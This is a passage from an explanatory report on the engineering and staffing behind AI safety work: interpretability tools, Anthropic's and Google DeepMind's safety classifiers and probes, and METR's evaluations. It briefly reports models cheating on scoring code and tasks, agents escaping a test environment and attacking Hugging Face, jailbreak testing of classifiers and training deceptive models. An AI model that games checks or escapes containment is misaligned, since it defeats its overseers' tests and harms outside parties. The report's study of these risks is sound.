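Goodfire could have covered some of that difference by spending more on compute. Its run used about 480 GPU-hours, while 80 GPUs running for a week use about 13,400. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, Goodfire's run would cost roughly $1,400 and the week-long run $40,000. For a single dataset, an organisation with no suitable engineer might reasonably pay the extra and wait. The engineering becomes much more valuable when researchers want to try another layer, dataset or model, because they would otherwise pay the higher price every time.

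Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer Kimi, turning them up or down while the model was still writing its chain of thought (the reasoning it produces before an answer). The post shows examples of features and steering but doesn't report the autoencoder's reconstruction error or compare steering with simpler methods. The speeds it reports are plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked them, and the post ends with a recruitment notice for researchers and engineers. Goodfire had done similar work before. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, it released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1 (671 billion parameters), both trained using its own inference engine.

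Other people have since packaged some of this engineering as free software. *vLLM Lens* describes an add-on for vLLM that reads and changes activations on models spread over many GPUs and machines. In its developers' tests, the add-on was 8 to 44 times faster than existing tools on a single GPU, though they expected a planned version of one competitor, nnsight, to catch up. The add-on is less flexible than its competitors. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, users must edit the source code to add a new kind of hook, which the developers suggest leaving to a coding agent. In August 2026, Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, released the engine behind the site, which he describes in *Introducing: interp-engine*. A group that uses these tools no longer needs to modify an inference server, but it still needs the GPUs and someone who can keep a large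 model running on them.

### Sharing a model that is already running

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) removes those requirements too. It keeps large open models loaded on its own machines and lets researchers experiment on them over the internet. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The US National Science Foundation helps fund it.

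Researchers write their experiments with a library called nnsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue the sentence "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one layer to 10 makes the model give the opposite answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth". With nnsight, this intervention takes three lines of code. Adding the option `remote=True` runs it on NDIF instead of the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can use the same approach on a model fifty times larger.

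When the researcher runs this code, nnsight records the operations as an "intervention graph" instead of carrying them out immediately. The model's computation is also a graph of values and operations. Connections called getters carry values from the model's graph into the intervention graph, and setters carry the results back. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a researcher can use a value from layer 10 to change layer 20 but can't do the reverse in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. NDIF inserts the experiment into its copy of the model, runs the two together, and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

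This arrangement lets several researchers share one copy of a model without interfering with each other. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon also gives its researchers remote access to a model's internals. But Garçon runs whatever code they write, so sharing a copy would be unsafe and each user needs a separate one.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same models on a dedicated machine. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the dedicated machine but was negligible on NDIF, where the model was already loaded. They then timed a standard experiment, which replaces some activations with those from another prompt, on a batch of 32 examples. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

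NDIF gives researchers free access to models including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1, but it is a poor fit for a job like Goodfire's. One of the paper's tests used a connection that carried 60 megabytes per second, and downloading 33 terabytes at that rate would take more than six days. Researchers can avoid the download by training a small neural network on NDIF's machines, since nnsight supports training loops. But even at Goodfire's speed, 3 billion tokens would occupy an eight-GPU machine for 60 hours, and other people are waiting to use it.

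NDIF also cannot reach closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer this kind of access without revealing its weights, and encourage companies to do so. An outsider can study how Kimi represents deception, but only the company that trained a closed model can check whether that model represents it the same way.

The NDIF team also looked for evidence that engineering problems were keeping researchers away from large models. It examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the score of the largest open model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, and guessing would score about 25%. Much better open models had become available during that time, and the team suggests that researchers didn't use them partly because they were hard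 to run.

That is likely, but the survey of papers can't show how important it was. Researchers also choose small models because experiments finish sooner, earlier papers used them, or a simple behaviour is easier to explain in a simple model. It would be more informative to see whether researchers who gain access to NDIF move to larger models.

### Autoencoders that someone else has trained

Google DeepMind dealt with a different part of the problem by training autoencoders and giving them away. The first collection covers the Gemma 2 models, one of which the company later used in its test of linear probes. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Training the collection took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

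It also took about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk space. The team saved activations at three places in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For the larger model, 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), three times the size of Goodfire's whole dataset. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once. Storing them also let the team retrain an autoencoder with different settings whenever they wanted.

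Reading the data back was also a problem, because an autoencoder is a shallow network that finishes each training step quickly and immediately needs new data. Training one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed required reading more than one gibibyte per second from disk. The engineers set up servers that read each batch once and sent it to several training jobs, such as jobs testing different levels of sparsity. A job that fell behind could get the batches it missed when the servers went through the data again.

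Unlike Anthropic's engineers, Lieberum and colleagues saved some work by shuffling activations only within groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but did not test this systematically. If they are right, other groups can do without a large part of Anthropic's shuffling system.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced a second collection, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first had covered only three layers of the largest Gemma 2 model. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor. Google DeepMind reports training more than 1 trillion parameters in total, but does not give the computation used as a share of GPT-3's.

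Some of the new tools look for features that are spread over several layers, which an autoencoder trained on one layer can miss. These tools need a lot of computing resources because features in each layer help to reconstruct the activations of that layer and all later ones. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such connections, so 20 layers have 210 and 40 layers have 820. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that skipping inactive features kept the growth in computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. The number of parameters in the tools still grew with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to split them over many processors. The team trained tools that connect every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the other models, the multi-layer tools cover four layers.

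Callum McDougall did most of the work on the second collection, using training code adapted from the first. This suggests that good infrastructure can greatly reduce the number of engineers a later project needs, although he also had help with the evaluations and access to Google's computers.

Anyone can download both collections for free. A user has to run only the Gemma model, and the largest version, at 54 gigabytes, fits on one H100. Researchers have used the first collection to study hallucinations and to uncover secret knowledge in a model. But the autoencoders work only with the models they were trained for. A researcher who wants to examine Kimi, or a Gemma model that further training has changed a lot, may need new autoencoders and most of the engineering behind them. The largest Gemma 3 model also has less than 3% as many parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, so it may lack the behaviour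 a safety researcher wants to study.

### Renting the machinery for training

NDIF and Gemma Scope mainly help researchers study existing models, but many safety experiments involve changing a model, for example by training it to deceive. Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes of memory, the combined memory of 200 H100s.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, splits the model across the company's GPUs and keeps them running, while the researcher controls the data and the training objective. VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here* explains that researchers write their own training loop in Python and call a few basic operations. These include `forward_backward`, which runs the model on some examples and works out how its weights should change, and `sample`, which generates text.

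Tinker keeps the price down by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to it as the product of two thin matrices, one 10,000 by 32 and the other 32 by 10,000. Together they contain 640,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Because the original weights never change, many customers can share the same machines, each with their own small correction.

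Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists a price of $4.84 per million tokens for training Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $48. The same job on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would cost $320. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model also has to generate text to learn from. Even so, an individual researcher can afford experiments at a scale that used to require a team of engineers.

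The customer gives up control over which models are available. *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* announced that Thinking Machines was opening the service to everyone and adding Kimi K2 Thinking, then the largest model on offer. Thinking Machines retired the model on 12 June 2026, along with all its Llama models. Someone who had trained a deceptive version of Kimi K2 Thinking on Tinker in the spring could not repeat the training there in the autumn, and neither could anyone trying to check the result.

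LoRA also prevents researchers from using Tinker to retrain all of a model's weights, train a model from scratch or change its architecture. Tinker's basic operations don't return activations, so a researcher who trains a deceptive model on it and wants to study the model's activations must run the model somewhere else. For a trillion-parameter model, that requires at least eight GPUs and someone who can extract the activations.

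## Moving a safety technique into a deployed model

A safety technique that works on a very large model in an experiment may fail in a product, where users are waiting for answers and the company pays for every token. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published detailed accounts of adapting a safety classifier for use in a product. Anthropic's classifier was hard to bypass almost from the start, and much of the later work went into making it cheap to run and keeping it from disrupting ordinary users.

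### What a product demands

A chatbot shows its reply as the model writes it. A safety check that waited for the whole reply would leave users looking at a blank screen, so the check has to run while the model is writing and use little compute.

Even a low rate of wrong refusals affects many people. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. If its classifier refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, it makes 9,500 correct refusals and about a million wrong ones each day, so about 99% of its refusals are wrong.

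Companies can train a model to behave more safely, but the same training may make it worse at coding or following instructions. A separate classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model worse at coding, but it can still block a programmer's legitimate question about security.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two language models, each fine-tuned for this job. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as Claude writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

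The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A version of Claude without the usual refusal training writes requests in each category and then answers them. The team expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples, adding known jailbreaks, and including harmless requests collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the list and generate new data instead of gathering examples by hand.

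The output classifier is harder to train because each label describes a whole reply, while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. If zₜ is its raw score after token t, and σ converts a score into a probability, the training uses this prediction:

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

Training on the maximum token score matches how the product behaves, since the system can't take back a decision to cut a reply off. But each update then corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team therefore started with ω at 0 and gradually raised it to 1. In a test on jailbreak attempts, the finished system cut the reply off too late in 1.17% of cases.

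### From 44% refusals to a usable system

The prototype used two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. Anthropic offered outsiders money to break it, and about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of the forbidden questions. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

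For the next version, the team greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and made the training data more varied. It also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. The new classifiers increased the cost of inference by 23.7% and, on 5,000 real conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The drop from 44% to 0.38% makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the new version screened only for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a 25-fold reduction. The 0.38% also amounts to only 19 conversations out of 5,000, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

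The team estimated the added cost from Anthropic's price list. An average exchange contained 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the exchange would cost about 6.7 cents. Having Haiku read all 19,930 tokens would cost 1.6 cents, or about 24% as much. Classifiers the size of Sonnet would have added almost 90% to the cost, so most of the saving came from choosing a smaller model.

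The 2025 paper reported only automated tests of the usable version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. People had spent thousands of hours attacking an unusable version, so the paper did not show how well the usable one would withstand human attackers.

The human testing also exposed a bug in the software around the classifiers. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the output classifier had flagged the output and the bug had let up to 128 more tokens through. Anthropic's team later listed reliable infrastructure as a security requirement, because such bugs can make even a perfect classifier ineffective.

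### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems, starting with their own implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Share of production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

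The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the prompt that led to it. Its developers introduced it because testers had got past classifiers that checked prompts and replies separately. It was more accurate but needed 50% more compute, because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller model that had read the replies.

To reduce compute, the team put a lighter classifier in front of a stronger one. The first classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% to the second, which makes the decision. The first can raise many false alarms because an alarm only sends the exchange to the second for a closer look. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the first uses about 0.33. Together they average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that.

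This cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but more of the saving came from the update to the stronger classifier than from the cascade arrangement. That update, which included a newer base model and faster serving software, had already cut the cost by a factor of 3 on its own.

Since the lightweight classifier now accounted for most of the added compute, the team replaced it with a linear probe, the simple tool that had beaten sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test. The probe uses activations that Claude already computes, so it adds very little work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and activations 4,096 numbers wide. A probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

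Training the probe raised the same difficulty as training the output classifier. A harmful reply may begin innocently, and ordinary training would punish the probe for recognising that. The team first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. It then weighted the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Most of the weight falls on the passages that the probe finds most suspicious, so it can call a harmless opening harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless reply, a confident alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. For deployment, the team replaced the 16-token average with a running average that requires storing only one number between tokens.

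In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's score (45%). The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. Throughout December 2025, the team ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring real requests without affecting the replies. It flagged 0.05% of requests.

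Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The table suggests a smaller improvement, because the team's own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production requests. The final system refuses about a third fewer than that, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems did. The reduction in added computation is much larger. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7%. Those percentages refer to different main models, but the table shows a similar fall, by a factor of almost 29.

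The new system uses less compute than the 2025 design and seems to protect at least as well. Testers found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the rate they found them in the 2025 design, they would have found between three and four. The difference is encouraging, but they found too few weaknesses to establish how much safer the new system is.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* lists what each of its 29 authors did. Six people developed the probes and classifiers. Fourteen, including two of those six, built the infrastructure to run them.

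### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced a similar problem with requests for help with cyberattacks, which look much like ordinary questions about defending a computer system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tried to detect these requests with probes that read the activations of one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes check only what users send.

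To choose thresholds and compare methods, the team combined several error rates into one weighted average. Wrong flags on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and wrong flags on legitimate security questions 2. Missed attacks had a much lower weight than wrong flags on ordinary traffic because attacks are very rare.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts that long is expensive because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. When the team did it with custom data-loading software, training cost 22 times as much. Probes trained on short prompts cost less but often failed on long ones. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests in long prompts, because 90 suspicious tokens among 900,000 make up only 0.01% of the average.

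Taking the highest score solves this but creates more false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. One probe of this type caught every harmful long prompt but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The team chose a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Although this probe was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

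This probe had an overall weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, scored 2.04% but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. Kramár and colleagues had first given a missed attack a weight of 1, which put the probe ahead, with 0.88% to Flash's 1.32%. They raised the weight to 5 because the lower weight led to very high rates of missed attacks. A company has to decide how many annoyed users it will accept for each attack it stops, and that decision can change which classifier scores best.

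The team also let the probe handle clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and overlapped. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapted to the defence.

Google DeepMind recommends saving activations to disk for training probes, as it did for Gemma Scope, so that researchers can quickly try new designs. Anthropic's team found it faster to run the model again during training. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of layers each probe reads. Anthropic's probe reads all of them, so saving activations from a 46-layer model would mean storing and loading 46 times as much data as for a single layer.

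The findings in Kramár's paper informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements list 15 people on a separate team who worked on adding probes to the production model.

### Two kinds of job

That division of labour seems to be common. MATS Research, which runs AI safety fellowships, interviewed hiring managers and research leads in late 2025 and found that frontier AI companies treat research and implementation as separate roles. Researchers explore and test new ideas, and implementers turn them into production systems, where a safety improvement must not weaken instruction following, coding or factual accuracy. Companies fill the implementation roles largely from their existing engineers, who know the company's systems and standards. Former fellows have a better chance at the research roles, especially if they have a particular skill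 such as evaluating language models.

According to MATS Research, implementation work "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". This is true of the final tests. Only Anthropic can run a classifier on a month of Claude's traffic, and only Google can measure how a probe affects the cost of serving Gemini. Outsiders also can't check whether a new kind of safety training conflicts with the rest of a company's training.

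Outsiders can still study parts of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with an AI model. On Anthropic's own traffic, those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The public data overestimated refusals by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, which would be close enough to rule out a design like the 2025 prototype. An outside group could also measure how much computation a probe requires by running it on an open-weight model with an inference server like the one Goodfire modified.

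Outside research has already influenced these products. Google DeepMind's chosen probe uses a windowed average from a 2025 paper by Alex McKenzie and colleagues and an attention mechanism that Kantamneni and colleagues introduced in their study of sparse autoencoders. FAR.AI and the British and American government AI institutes tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers by trying to break them. Outsiders are therefore well placed to invent methods and find their weaknesses. They would help companies more by reporting the rate of wrong refusals on public chats, the cost per token and the results on very long prompts, alongside the usual accuracy figures.

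Outsiders find it harder to become implementers. The people MATS Research interviewed suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, so they could practise working on other people's software. That would teach them a general skill, but not how Anthropic's or Google's systems work. For someone who wants to put safety techniques into products, an ordinary engineering job at one of these companies may be a better route than a fellowship.

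### Moving engineers inside a company

If a company staffs implementation from within, the number of people doing it depends partly on what else the company asks its engineers to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after its security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

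Fortune (2026) reported the same number but attributed it to Anthropic, so nobody has confirmed it independently. If the number is right, Anthropic moved more people than the 119 Glass.ai estimated were working on safety there in March.

This was mostly conventional security work, such as blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters and removing accounts with unnecessary access to model weights, so it doesn't show that 150 product engineers could have done alignment research. But Constitutional Classifiers++ needed more people for infrastructure than for methods, and building software that runs reliably under heavy traffic is much closer to what product engineers already do.

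In the same month, Anthropic made a choice more directly related to alignment when it froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks on which its models practise. Staff had been producing these tasks faster than reviewers could check them, and Anthropic had found that tasks a model can cheat on contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, the company rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, reinstating them only once someone had fixed them. Before April, it had the engineers to do this but was using them to produce more environments.

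At a company of Anthropic's size, the shortage of engineers for implementation work is partly a matter of priorities. Anthropic moved product engineers to safety work when the danger seemed urgent enough, which delayed features by several months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that many of its safety goals will need large efforts across the company. A small nonprofit like FAR.AI has no product engineers to move, so it must hire the people it lacks.

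## METR: enough money, too few people

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has no product engineers to move either. Small nonprofits often lack both money and staff, which makes it hard to tell whether a grant would fill their vacancies, but METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says that she can raise the money and still can't find enough people.

METR measures what advanced AI systems can do on their own, and whether they could undermine the tests and safeguards around them. Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022. According to Business Standard, it grew out of the evaluation work of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. Its best-known result is a graph of how quickly AI agents have progressed to longer tasks. The graph has become important to forecasts of when AI might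 transform the economy.

### Barnes's claim

Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that a lack of talent, rather than money, was holding METR back. METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (3 August 2026), a longer account of the interview in Chinese, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. Neev Parikh, a researcher at METR, said that the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

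METR's funding had improved quickly. The *November 2025 progress report* (2025) appealed for donations and said that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By the time Business Standard wrote about the interview, METR had secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, nearly five times that total. Barnes's claim therefore describes 2026 and might not have been true a year earlier.

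### What METR pays

METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and the advertised figures support this. In May 2026, OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher to study the risks of AI systems that help to build their own successors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR's highest advertised salary was $58,000 above the top of that range and almost three times the most that FAR.AI offered its infrastructure engineer. These are the tops of ranges for different jobs, and perhaps few recruits are paid that much.

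METR can't offer equity, however, a difference its president, Chris Painter, mentioned to Business Insider. If OpenAI offered a researcher $445,000 in salary and shares worth another $400,000 a year, the researcher would give up $342,000 a year by taking METR's top salary instead. Equity in these companies is also becoming easier to sell, since Anthropic went public in the autumn of 2026.

METR has enough money to hire more people at its current salaries, but probably not enough to outbid frontier AI companies for long, so its shortage of people is partly a shortage of money. If it matched the hypothetical offer of $845,000 for 35 new employees, it would double its staff at a cost of about $30 million a year, and the $71 million would last less than two and a half years even if METR spent it on nothing else. To protect its independence, METR also turns down donations from frontier AI companies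 and their employees, although it accepts free computing from the companies.

### How METR builds a test

METR's work may also show signs of the shortage. Its graph relies on a measure called the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may take only minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. To measure horizons, METR needs a large collection of tasks, called a suite, and an estimate of how long each one takes a person.

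Someone first has to write each task. Suppose the task is to find and fix whatever makes a model-training program give different results each time it runs. Neither the AI agent nor the person whose time METR measures has seen the program before, so the author has to supply everything they need. The author also writes code that scores the result automatically. It must accept every correct repair, including ones the author never thought of, and reject a change that only makes the program print the same answer every time.

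METR then pays people to attempt the task. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If two people succeed in 10 and 40 hours, the geometric mean is √(10 × 40), or 20 hours, while the ordinary average is 25. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

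METR tests a model by running it six times on each task, which makes roughly 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing. METR also has to check for cheating, such as an agent finding the scoring code and writing a solution that satisfies it without doing the work. Automatic searches flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

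Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's time horizon is h hours, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task. METR chooses the h and β that best match the results. This works well only if the suite contains plenty of tasks that the model fails. If it completes almost everything, many different horizons fit the results about equally well.

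### Running out of long tasks

METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026. Only five of them take a person 16 hours or longer, so failing one more of those would lower a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

The models caught up with the new suite almost at once. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated" and said that METR would have to design longer tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its graph that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

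METR could easily afford to pay people to attempt more long tasks. Suppose it wants three successful attempts at each of fifty 16-hour tasks. If half of all attempts fail, and the failures take as long as the successes, METR needs six attempts per task, or 4,800 hours of work. At $150 an hour, this would cost $720,000, about 1% of the $71 million.

Staff time would be harder to find. If an engineer needs three weeks to write each task, automate its scoring and fix the faults that contractors discover, fifty tasks would take one engineer 150 weeks, or about three years. METR would also need contractors with the right skills, most of whom probably already have jobs. Twenty contractors working full time would need six weeks to finish the attempts.

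Longer tasks make this worse. One METR researcher guessed in early 2026 that agents would have a time horizon of over 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of the year, and that colleagues might struggle to write tasks that could measure it. Under the same assumptions, timing people on fifty 100-hour tasks would cost $4.5 million, which METR could still afford. But a contractor who could fit a 16-hour task into a weekend would have to take two and a half weeks off work for a 100-hour one.

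METR also has to run the models again whenever it changes the suite. METR (2026) produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the previous suite. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and METR judged that some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. It did not cite staffing as a reason.

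METR says that it has limited capacity to evaluate newer models and may skip some releases. Its time horizons page, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon estimate. This is better evidence of a shortage than an unfilled vacancy, because we can name the missing measurements. But METR also chooses which models to evaluate, and it prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously.

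### The November update

METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on tasks relevant to AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. The times for these longer tasks are estimates. An expert might need an afternoon to estimate a task's length, while six people attempting a 100-hour task would need 15 weeks of work between them.

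METR saved less labour on the open-ended tasks. Code can check whether a program works but can't easily judge whether a new research idea is good, so METR's researchers had to do some of the scoring themselves. In one task they scored, AI models designed new evaluations, and the staff considered none of them useful. The update lists 11 contributors, equal to almost a third of the staff METR had in the summer.

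Estimating human times makes METR's horizons less reliable, but has less effect on the measured rate at which they grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published nine days after the update, allowed for the uncertainty in METR's human times, including those METR had estimated because nobody had completed the task. The doubling time, which measures how quickly horizons grow, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 16 hours could then be as short as 7 hours or as long as 37.

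METR's method also excludes people who give up or fail. If one person finishes a task in ten hours and three others fail, METR records ten hours, although most skilled people would need longer. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

This suggests that METR can track the rate of progress fairly well with rough estimates, as long as they are equally wrong for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that grows with task length. If METR gives the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the times it records for those tasks will be too short. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the best models, and its graph would show slower progress than there was. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a week's work unsupervised needs accurate times for long tasks, and METR would need more people to provide them.

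Even with perfect timings, task length would be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking 30. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. He recommends publishing plots of this relationship alongside the horizons, especially as suites come to include longer tasks. Even if METR timed more people, it would still need someone with statistical training to do this.

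### Incidents and embedded evaluators

While METR was renewing its suite, companies and governments were asking it to do other work. It assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, found that the model repeatedly cheated on difficult tasks, and reported this to OpenAI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how hundreds of agents came to take part. Such an investigation needs experienced people at short notice, and METR has to take them off other projects.

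METR has also begun placing evaluators inside companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If they worked full time, the project took 44 weeks of staff time. Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. If all four companies in the risk assessment made the same arrangement with different people, METR would need 24 evaluators, more than two-thirds of its staff of 35.

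More staff would not make these evaluations fully independent, because companies decide how much access METR gets. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions are a more immediate obstacle than the number of evaluators for outsiders who want to check METR's conclusions.

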